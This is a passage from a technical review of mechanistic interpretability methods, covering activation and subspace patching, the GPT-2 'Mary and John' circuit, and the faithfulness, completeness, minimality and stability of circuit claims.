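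Some experimenters patch several adjacent layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that jointly patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as patching each layer alone and adding up the effects. Layers may do something together that none does alone, and a joint patch also stops corrupted information from re-entering between them. A peak found this way is evidence about the whole window and doesn't show that its middle layer is responsible for the effect.

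### Patching a single direction

A head or an MLP layer may carry several features at once, so researchers also patch along a single direction in an activation. If h_A is the activation on the source prompt, h_B the activation on the prompt receiving the patch, and v a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Researchers can patch an activation along a single direction, v, by replacing only its component along v with the value from another prompt. They can choose v with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction until the patch has the desired effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can have that effect even when the model doesn't normally use v.

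The simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and its output is their sum weighted by (0, 2, 1). Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first also varies with x, but it has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, and researchers call such a unit dormant.

Suppose the network receives 1, so its hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with hidden state (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The patch left the third unit unchanged and used the variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the dormant second unit.

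Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the task, for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. Patching along the direction they found reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the MLP's entire activation strengthened the right answer by 8%. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect.

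By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, which reverses the model's preference on average. Patching the direction without the part that the name-copying heads' queries ignore reduced it by 127.5%, and patching the whole stream reduced it by 123.6%. So the search method can find directions the model uses, but changing the output as intended isn't enough to identify them.

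Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, and they think these directions reflect how networks actually represent information. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because even the third unit of the toy network fails it. Removing that part from the unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what remains moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the way to 5.

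That calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The direction (1, 1, 0) also passes, because the network has a single output and both directions have the same connected part. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is good or bad.

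Comparing the patch along one direction with a patch of the whole component gives stronger evidence. If the first two units are the MLP and the third is the residual stream that bypasses it, patching both MLP units gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, although the patch along (1, 1, 0) had raised it to 5. The MLP in GPT-2 shows the same contrast. Makelov and colleagues cannot exclude the possibility that the layer contains two real signals that cancel each other, but they find it unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights.

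Wu and colleagues also point out that the patches in MLP layers changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already defended measuring the logit difference, because several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts about half of the difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. In their experiments on factual recall, patches did change answers, and the effect disappeared once they removed the disconnected part. The low rate is a fair criticism of the name task example, but it doesn't remove the general problem.

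### Moving a computation to another prompt

Quirke asked whether a head that passes the usual tests carries a computation that works elsewhere. He distinguished four kinds of evidence. Ablation tests necessity, a linear probe tests decodability, and the other two tests use patching.

In same-prompt repair, he set a head's output to zero at every position, then restored its clean values only at the prompt positions or only at the answer positions. The score is the share of the ablation damage that the restored values repair. In cross-prompt transfer, he copied the head's output from a source prompt into a target prompt that asks for a different operation. For example, the source might ask for the time some hours after noon, and the target for the time some hours before noon. If the head's output carries "addition", the target's answer should move towards the result of adding.

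A higher score for that result could come from something other than the operation, because the patch moves much else too. Quirke therefore used matched controls.

| Control | What the experimenter patches in | What a large effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | A prompt with the same operation but different surface form | The patch moves general context |
| Same answer | A prompt with the same answer but a different operation | The patch moves the answer or other broad information |
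| Same prompt | The target's own clean activation | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
| Matched random | A random change of equal size | The size of the change explains the effect |

Time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looked promising because the ablation there had been selective. Quirke studied head 0.0, the most selective head in the set. Restoring its clean output in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer positions. Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, making that answer about 3.4 times as probable.

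The patch moved general context from the source prompt, and nothing in the result was specific to addition. In the control, patching from a prompt with the same computation raised the score by 1.338 nats, a factor of about 3.8. Scores for answers in the wrong format rose too. Without the control, the result would have looked like a transfer of addition. A first-layer head could plausibly move general context, because it reads only token embeddings and so passes on information about which words and numbers the prompt contains.

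Transfer failed differently for other heads. Prompt-side repair recovered 0.95 of the damage from ablating a comparison head in Llama-3-8B, but transferring the head's output lowered the source answer's log-probability by 0.21. For a date head in a Mistral model, prompt-side repair recovered all of the damage, but transfer changed the score by only 0.001. Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads with prompt-side repair of at least 0.7, and none transferred a computation cleanly.

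Part of the gap may come from zero ablation, which also deletes any output that is the same on every prompt and that later layers rely on. Restoring such an output would repair almost all the damage, but moving it between prompts would change almost nothing. The Mistral result fits this pattern, even though a probe could read some task information from the head.

Interpreting a null result also requires evidence that the method could have detected a transfer. Quirke's first positive control used a function vector, a direction averaged from prompts containing examples of a task. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task unclear raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite task, the same vector left the success rate at 0.00.

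The second positive control was a two-layer model trained to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit. One of three training runs produced a compact direction that carried the choice of operation. Adding this direction raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. The other two runs produced no such direction, so they could not be used to test the method.

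These controls show that additions to the residual stream can supply a missing task and, in one tiny model, override a stated one. Neither shows that patching a real model's attention head could override an explicit instruction. Quirke accepts this limit and does not claim that there are no portable states. He ran the full set of controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per kind of task. The figures for transfer between heads lack complete confidence intervals. He tested no larger models and did not run the transfer test on MLPs. His result is best read as showing that a head can be necessary, readable and repairable without passing this transfer test.

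### Whether a head's role must transfer

A claim that an activation carries a reusable instruction, such as "add", predicts what the activation will do in a new prompt, so it is fair to ask for evidence of transfer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Position* about refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If changing an activation changes refusals, that supports a claim about the tested conditions, but not about new kinds of attack.

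Requiring a head's output to work in another prompt is a poor test of many other claims about what a head does. A previous-token head follows a general rule, but each of its outputs depends on the text it came from. Moving that output into another prompt inserts a record of the wrong token, and the model may well do worse. Copy suppression is similar, because head 10.7's output lowers the probability of the particular word that earlier layers predicted in that sentence.

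Transfer can also fail when a head does carry part of an operation. If later components respond only when several heads give the same signal, as in the AND arrangement, patching one head into a subtraction prompt leaves the others signalling subtraction. The function vector is another reason for caution in interpreting failed transfers, since it clearly worked when the task was unclear but failed against an explicit instruction.

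A better way to test whether a head performs a particular step is to change the input to that step. For a previous-token head, the experimenter would replace a token and check whether the information the head writes about it at the next position changes to match. Path patching can then show whether a later head uses that information.

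## What a full circuit claim must show

A circuit claim covers many heads and connections, so it needs tests of the whole circuit as well as its parts. The "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small is a good case because Wang and colleagues published both the experiments they used to identify it and the tests it failed. They call the task indirect object identification, since "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave".

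The behaviour being explained is a preference between two names. The model almost always ranks "Mary" above "John", but it gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, presumably because it also counts any word other than the two names as an error. A circuit for the preference need not explain why the model expects a name there.

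### The route from the names to the answer

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. In the table, "S" stands for the subject, "John".

| Class | Heads | Where they act | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
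| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and signal the repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The last word, "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | The last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
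| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The last word | Take over copying when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They paired each sentence with one from the same template that contained three unrelated names. Using activations from the paired sentence, they path-patched one connection at a time and looked for large falls in the logit difference. They held the other heads at their original outputs but let the MLPs recompute, so a "direct" connection between two heads can pass through MLPs.

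The researchers identified the name movers and negative name movers by patching each head's connection to the logits. To test whether the name movers copy names in general, they took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

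The researchers next looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". The name movers' queries were the most likely route, because "Mary" comes early in the sentence and its keys can hold little information about what follows. The researchers patched connections into these queries and identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

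The S-inhibition heads might be sending the repeated name itself or its position. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Random names in the same positions removed the information about the name but kept the position, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the first two names reversed the position information but kept the repeated name, and the difference fell to −0.99. Across six such combinations, the results roughly followed

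logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The heads pass along a pointer to the first "John", and the name movers avoid that place.

The pointer comes from heads that act at the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified two duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) and two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9). Changing the position information in the outputs of these two classes had at least 88% of the effect of changing it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect.

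Finally, patching the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John" identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the previous token. This is good evidence for K-composition on this task. The researchers also looked for heads that act through the induction heads' queries, as in the alternative induction mechanism Olsson and colleagues described, but found no significant effect.

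The evidence is stronger for some parts of the circuit than for others. A further search through the S-inhibition heads' keys found heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less clear. Wang and colleagues did not check the functions of the duplicate-token and induction heads in the weights, or work out how an induction head's output serves as a pointer.

The researchers found the backup name movers by accident. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they knocked out the three they knew of, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching without those three and used a cut-off they call arbitrary to select eight heads that now affected the output directly. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second.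 "Backup name mover" therefore describes what these heads do as a group after a particular ablation, but it fits some of the individual heads poorly.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names from the same template. An average over the task's own sentences would have left useful information in place, because those sentences all repeat a name.

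Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only circuit C is intact, and F(M) that of the full model. Faithfulness requires a small value of

|F(M) − F(C)|

The full model's preference measured 3.56, and the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of it. All the MLPs stayed in place during this test.

Wang and colleagues built a simpler, "naive" circuit from the name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous-token heads, with two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, but its faithfulness gap was smaller, at 0.1. Choosing between the two on faithfulness alone would mean leaving out the negative and backup heads, although both affect what the model does.

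A circuit can be perfectly faithful but incomplete. Suppose heads A and B each suffice for the answer, so the logit difference is 4 if at least one is present and 0 if both are missing. If the proposed circuit is {A}, it is faithful because it matches the full model's logit difference of 4, but incomplete because it omits B.

| Heads removed from both | Circuit {A} | Full model {A, B} | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
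| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The first row is the faithfulness test, which the circuit {A} passes perfectly. Removing A from both the circuit and the model shows that the circuit is missing B, which still produces the answer in the model.

Completeness extends this comparison to every set K of heads in the circuit. The incompleteness score is

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

where the backslash means "without". The score should be small for every K. The circuit {A, B} passes, since it matches the model whichever heads are removed.

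A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets of heads, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. They removed some sets chosen at random and some whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model in both tests, while the naive circuit did much worse than the model after the same removals.

The third method searched for failures by building each set one head at a time, at each step adding a head with a large effect from a random group of candidates. It found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The 26-head circuit did about as badly as the naive one on this test.

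The circuit therefore fails Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which requires a small score for every set. The random and class tests still show that the circuit predicts the effect of many removals, including the most natural ones. But the sets with large scores mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

### Minimality

A circuit could pass both tests by including the entire model, so a third criterion checks for unnecessary parts. Minimality requires that for every head v in the circuit there is some set K of other circuit heads for which

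|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. This is the change from removing v once K is already gone. In the example with A and B, removing A alone changes nothing. Removing it after B lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit.

Wang and colleagues tested S-inhibition head 7.9 by first removing the other three heads in its class, which left a logit difference of 0.92. Removing 7.9 as well lowered it to 0.24, a drop equal to 19% of the model's normal logit difference. Removing backup head 9.0 had little effect even under favourable conditions. The logit difference fell from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to about 1% of the normal value.

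Every head in the circuit reached at least 1%. The test is lenient because the researchers could choose a different K for each head and needed only one that worked. The criterion also sets no threshold for a "large" effect. The scores support including the S-inhibition heads far more strongly than including head 9.0.

### A second meaning of completeness

Many later papers use "completeness" to mean how much removing the circuit damages the model. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adopts this meaning because a small sample of sets K may give an unreliable answer. This version needs only one removal, but a circuit can do well on it and still leave out a working alternative.

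Suppose the answer requires head S and at least one of heads A and B. The logit difference is 4 when this condition holds and 0 otherwise. The proposed circuit is {S, A}.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only S and A | 4, as in the full model | Perfectly faithful |
| Remove S and A from the model | 0 | Complete in the later sense |
| Remove A from both | Circuit 0, model 4 | Incomplete in Wang and colleagues' sense |

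Suppose a circuit contains components A and S, and a component B outside the circuit can replace A but depends on S. Removing the whole circuit destroys the behaviour because B cannot work without S, so the test does not reveal that B can replace A. Something similar could happen in GPT-2 if the backup name movers depend on the same S-inhibition heads as the name movers.

When K is empty, Wang and colleagues' score is the faithfulness gap. When K is the whole circuit, the score compares the model without the circuit to a model with every head knocked out, which is close to the later test. A circuit can pass in both cases but fail for some other K, as {S, A} does.

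The later test also doesn't measure whether the circuit can work alone. If the answer requires both A and B, removing A destroys it, so {A} gets a perfect score even though A cannot produce the answer by itself.

Papers differ on whether a high or low completeness score is better. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) define completeness as the share of the right answer's probability that remains after the circuit is removed, so 0 is ideal. They studied a small language model that completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of the answer's probability when they set everything outside it to zero. Setting the circuit itself to zero left 20%, a completeness of 0.2. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) subtracts the remaining performance from 1, so higher scores are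 better.

That paper also shows why removal experiments need a control. One image model was tested on 1,500 images, with scores averaged over circuits of different sizes. Removing the discovered circuits destroyed 99.6% of the measured performance, but removing randomly chosen features also destroyed 78.1%. The faithfulness scores differed much more, at 94.1% for the discovered circuits and 30.2% for the random ones. Large damage after removal is therefore weak evidence unless removing the same number of other components of the same kind does much less damage.

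*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) calls the removal test "localization", which avoids some of the confusion, and combines it with versions of faithfulness and minimality, all under idealised conditions. An induction circuit passed two of the three tests, and a circuit that completes Python documentation passed only minimality.

### Automated circuit discovery

Path patching by hand takes a long time, so researchers have automated the search. The best-known method is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced. The researcher supplies task prompts, corrupted prompts, a graph G of the model and a threshold τ. The search then works as follows:

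1. Start with a candidate circuit H that contains every edge of G.
2. Begin at the output and take the edges into it one at a time. Replace what passes along an edge with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the candidate's. If the increase is below τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for each earlier component until the search reaches the input.

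For example, if deleting an edge raises the divergence from 0.20 to 0.23 and τ is 0.05, the edge goes.

The ACDC algorithm has reproduced some of what researchers found by hand. In GPT-2 small, it searched for the circuit that completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had already identified all 68, which included all five types of component in their circuit.

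The result for "Mary and John" was less complete. On 50 sentences from one template, ACDC took eight minutes and returned nine heads. All nine were among Wang and colleagues' 26, but they included neither negative name mover. With a much lower threshold, ACDC recovered the negative heads, but the resulting 443-edge graph also contained heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. These results do not support the claim in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, that ACDC rediscovered the complete circuit for this task.

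It is hard to know whether the extra heads were mistakes, because the hand-built circuit fails its own completeness test and a head outside it may still matter to the task. Agreement with that circuit is useful evidence that a search works, but a mismatch could come from an error in either the search or the circuit.

A more basic problem is that ACDC can miss redundant heads. Suppose again that A and B each suffice. If ACDC tests A's connection first, B keeps the output unchanged and the search deletes the connection. B is now essential, so the search keeps it and returns {B}. Testing in the opposite order gives {A}, and either circuit is faithful but incomplete.

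Gradient-based methods are faster because they estimate the effect of patching instead of patching each edge. If c is a component's output on the normal prompt and c* its output on the corrupted one, attribution patching estimates the effect of switching between them as

(c − c*) · ∂F/∂c

Here F is the chosen measure of success, and the gradient ∂F/∂c is its rate of change with respect to c. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all components. Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to the connections between components and keeps those with the largest estimated effects on F.

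The estimate assumes that the effect of a small change can be scaled up to a large one. When A and B both work, a small change in either doesn't affect the answer, so both gradients are close to zero and the search may miss both heads. Other methods, including Edge Pruning, give each edge a weight that blends its normal and corrupted values, then train these weights to match the model's output with as few edges as possible. They usually keep only one of A and B, because keeping both would add an edge without improving the match.

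Chen and colleagues combined the two directions of patching because restoring normal values finds redundant connections that inserting corrupted ones misses. They added both directions to ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning, and tested the modified methods on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the new circuits did more damage than removing original circuits with the same number of edges. The two sets of circuits were about equally faithful.

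No version of the search explains what the parts compute. ACDC's creators say that their method automates the removal of unneeded connections after a researcher has chosen the behaviour, prompts and graph, and that the researcher must still interpret the remaining parts. In the small model that completes Python documentation, earlier researchers had found that head 1.4 did two different jobs at different positions. ACDC's graph used the same nodes for that head at every position, so its output could not distinguish the two jobs.

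Chen and colleagues' most informative result also depended on human labels. They compared the connections found by an ACDC search with Wang and colleagues' head classes and found that redundant connections into a component almost always came from heads with the same function, while connections that had to work together usually came from heads with different functions. Without the labels, the search could have shown which connections were redundant, but not that they were doing the same job.

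### Requirements beyond head scores

A full circuit claim needs tests of connections as well as heads. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test knocked out heads but left all connections among the remaining heads intact, including those missing from their diagram. ACDC's creators later turned the diagram into a graph of 1,041 edges and disabled all the others. On their single template, the resulting circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. The two tests used different prompts and replacement values, so this figure is hard to compare with the original 87%, but the second test is better evidence for the proposed connections.

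The final output can also look right when the internal steps are wrong, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures effects inside the circuit as well. Ablating a circuit's features in one layer weakened its later features by an average of 54.5% in the discovered circuits and 35.6% in random ones. The difference supports the proposed connections, though much of the effect also occurs in random circuits.

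A circuit claim must also describe what each part does in a way that allows predictions. Calling a head a "name mover" implies that it will copy names that were not in the original experiment, and the test on OV matrices confirmed this. Korznikov and colleagues described one neuron in their circuit as representing hunger. When they forced its activation to a strongly negative value, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" rose.

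The claim must also specify which inputs it covers. Wang and colleagues used their account to design sentences outside the original set. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her something, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead produced this error only 0.4% of the time, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase.

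This result supports the idea that the model relies on detecting duplicates, but it doesn't show that the circuit explains how the model handles the new sentences. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the original analysis does not cover. Wang and colleagues also admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

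Lastly, a full claim should account for what the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do or what the MLPs contribute. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so "John" gets the higher logit, and knocking out the first MLP alone has a similar effect.

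## Whether a circuit result is stable and unique

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their 26-head circuit, GPT-2 small kept 87% of its preference for the right name. They got that figure using one ablation method and one family of sentences. Their 13-head "naive" circuit scored even higher, so a good score doesn't show that a circuit is unique. Later researchers have measured how much such results depend on the ablation method, the sample of prompts and the type of sentence. They have also tested whether different explanations can fit the same network equally well.

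### Changing the ablation

Testing a circuit requires choosing whether to ablate heads or connections, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that no two of seven earlier studies had made all the same choices. They then retested the "Mary and John" circuit in several ways. The original test replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages and counted a head as part of the circuit only at the token positions given in the circuit diagram.

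| Change to the original test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Insert outputs from other prompts instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads |
| Ignore the token positions in the diagram | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

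A score above 100% is also a failure, because it means the circuit's output favors "Mary" more strongly than the full model's does. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the positions in the diagram, the median score was well over 100%. They find this worrying because this test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. The connections missing from the diagram must, on balance, make the full model's output favor "Mary" less. ACDC's creators had obtained 79% by ablating connections, but they used outputs from other prompts and ignored token positions, both of which lower the score.

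Other circuits have matched the full model less closely. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes circuits made of learned features instead of attention heads. For one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence, the circuit in Pythia-70m had a logit difference 3.48 times that of the full model. For another kind, the logit difference of a circuit in a Gemma model was only 0.07 times that of the full model.

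The last row of the table concerns only how scores are averaged. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average by the model's average, which here gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Averaging the ratios for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Neither calculation is wrong, but readers can't compare two scores without knowing which calculation produced each.

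Some of the variation is reasonable, because the replacement values partly determine what the circuit has to do. In the "Mary and John" test, averages over sentences with three different names preserve the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Zeros delete that information, so the circuit has to supply it too. Miller and colleagues studied a circuit that recalls which of three sports a player is known for. When they replaced everything in the model with averages, accuracy was about a third, the same as random guessing. When they used values from a player of another sport instead, accuracy was zero, because those values favour the wrong answer.

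Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training, show how a circuit can depend on the type of ablation. One of them calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". A connection in it carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit. Resampling replaces it with identical information from another input, so the connection can be left out. In the ACDC paper, none of three automated searches fully recovered the circuits that zero ablation requires in this model and another Tracr model, but the searches had used resampling. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the searches to work on connections, and all three perfectly recovered the circuits that resampling requires. A benchmark that scores searches by their overlap with a known circuit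 therefore needs to use the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to run the searches.

### Changing the sample of prompts

Even with the method fixed, a different sample of prompts can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the importance of a connection e as an average over all the prompts that make up a task:

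μₑ = E[S(e, x, x*)]

Here S is the effect of patching the connection when x is the normal prompt and x* is the corrupted one. A researcher can only estimate the average of S from a sample, and then uses a cut-off to decide which connections to keep. If a connection's true importance is near the cut-off, a small error in the estimate can add it to the circuit or remove it.

The effects vary a lot. Méloux and colleagues patched each connection in GPT-2 small to measure its effect on each prompt, and the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, which estimates the same effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

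To find out how this affects whole circuits, they used bootstrapping, a standard way of estimating sampling error. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats. For each dataset, they searched for a circuit using a refined version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the normal and corrupted input. They compared each pair of resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. They also tried freshly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The results below are averages over GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters.

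| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Share of prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn from the same dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated for the same task | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 100 connections each with an index of 0.561 would share about 72 of them. Oddly, redrawing old prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did. A likely reason is that a redrawn dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats some of the rest, so the search uses fewer distinct prompts. If so, larger datasets would help. The paraphrasing figures are not strictly comparable with the others because they cover only two of the three tasks.

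Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. The average in their experiments was far below 0.8, although circuits were more consistent in GPT-2 small than in the Llama models.

Changing the settings of the search had an even larger effect. On the task of completing a date range with a later year, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, for an index of 0.086, yet they disagreed with the model at similar rates, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

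The lowest index, 0.071, came from the "Mary and John" task, where circuits of six and nine connections shared only one connection. This is weaker evidence of instability because both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so neither explained much. Two settings returned the same six-connection circuit, but its error was 0.69 under one and 0.82 under the other. The settings used different replacement values, which probably explains the difference and would fit what Miller and colleagues found.

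These experiments used only gradient-based searches, and the index counts every connection equally. A circuit might have a stable core of important connections while the minor ones vary. Méloux and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

### Changing the sentences

An average score can also hide poor results on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the "Mary and John" circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Dividing by a logit difference close to zero can produce such extremes, so they don't necessarily mean the circuit has a large error, but the wide middle range is harder to explain this way. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

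Prompts from outside the original templates are a harder test. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) repeated both names by inserting "Mary was happy" between the opening about the store and the part where John gives someone a drink. If the circuit discards every repeated name, it has no name left to output and should fail. Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences, but only on the full model. Nainani and colleagues tested 200 prompts of each type.

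| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The circuit succeeded and did better than the full model because the test gave it an advantage. The diagram includes a route to the heads that detect repeats from the second "John", but not from the second "Mary", which did not exist in the original sentences. Ablating everything outside the diagram therefore removes the evidence that "Mary" is repeated and leaves "John" as the only name to discard. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to the second "John" in the isolated circuit.

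Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new sentences. The same 26 heads mattered, and no others stood out. Adding 10 connections for the second "Mary" brought the circuit to 77% of the model's logit difference, and adding 20 for the sentences with three Marys brought it to 79%. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

That seems right for the list of heads, but not for the algorithm. The rule "discard any name that occurs twice" doesn't explain why the model still usually prefers "Mary" when both names occur twice. Nainani and colleagues partly explain this by the order of the names. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and previous-token head 2.2 mostly picks up whichever name came first. Other tasks may not reuse their components to the same extent, as Rai and colleagues found with their circuit for the contents of boxes.

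### Comparing circuits with random ones

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* addresses this with five statistical tests. Each starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers assume is true until the data make it very unlikely. In the first three tests below, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so rejecting it counts against the circuit, while in the other two, rejecting it counts in the circuit's favour. The last column covers four circuits that researchers had found in trained models: two in GPT-2 small, for names and for dates, and two in smaller transformers, for induction and for Python documentation.

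| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing any one connection matters more than removing a random, presumably useless one at least 90% of the time | Induction, documentation |
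| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | All four, against random circuits of limited size |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | All four against connections from outside the circuit, and all but documentation against connections from the whole model |

Two Tracr circuits passed the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, as they should, since their correct circuits are known.

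The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model, but not by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. A circuit passes the independence test if the test finds no relationship between the two sets of scores, which can also happen because there is too little data to detect one. The researchers did not measure how often this occurs.

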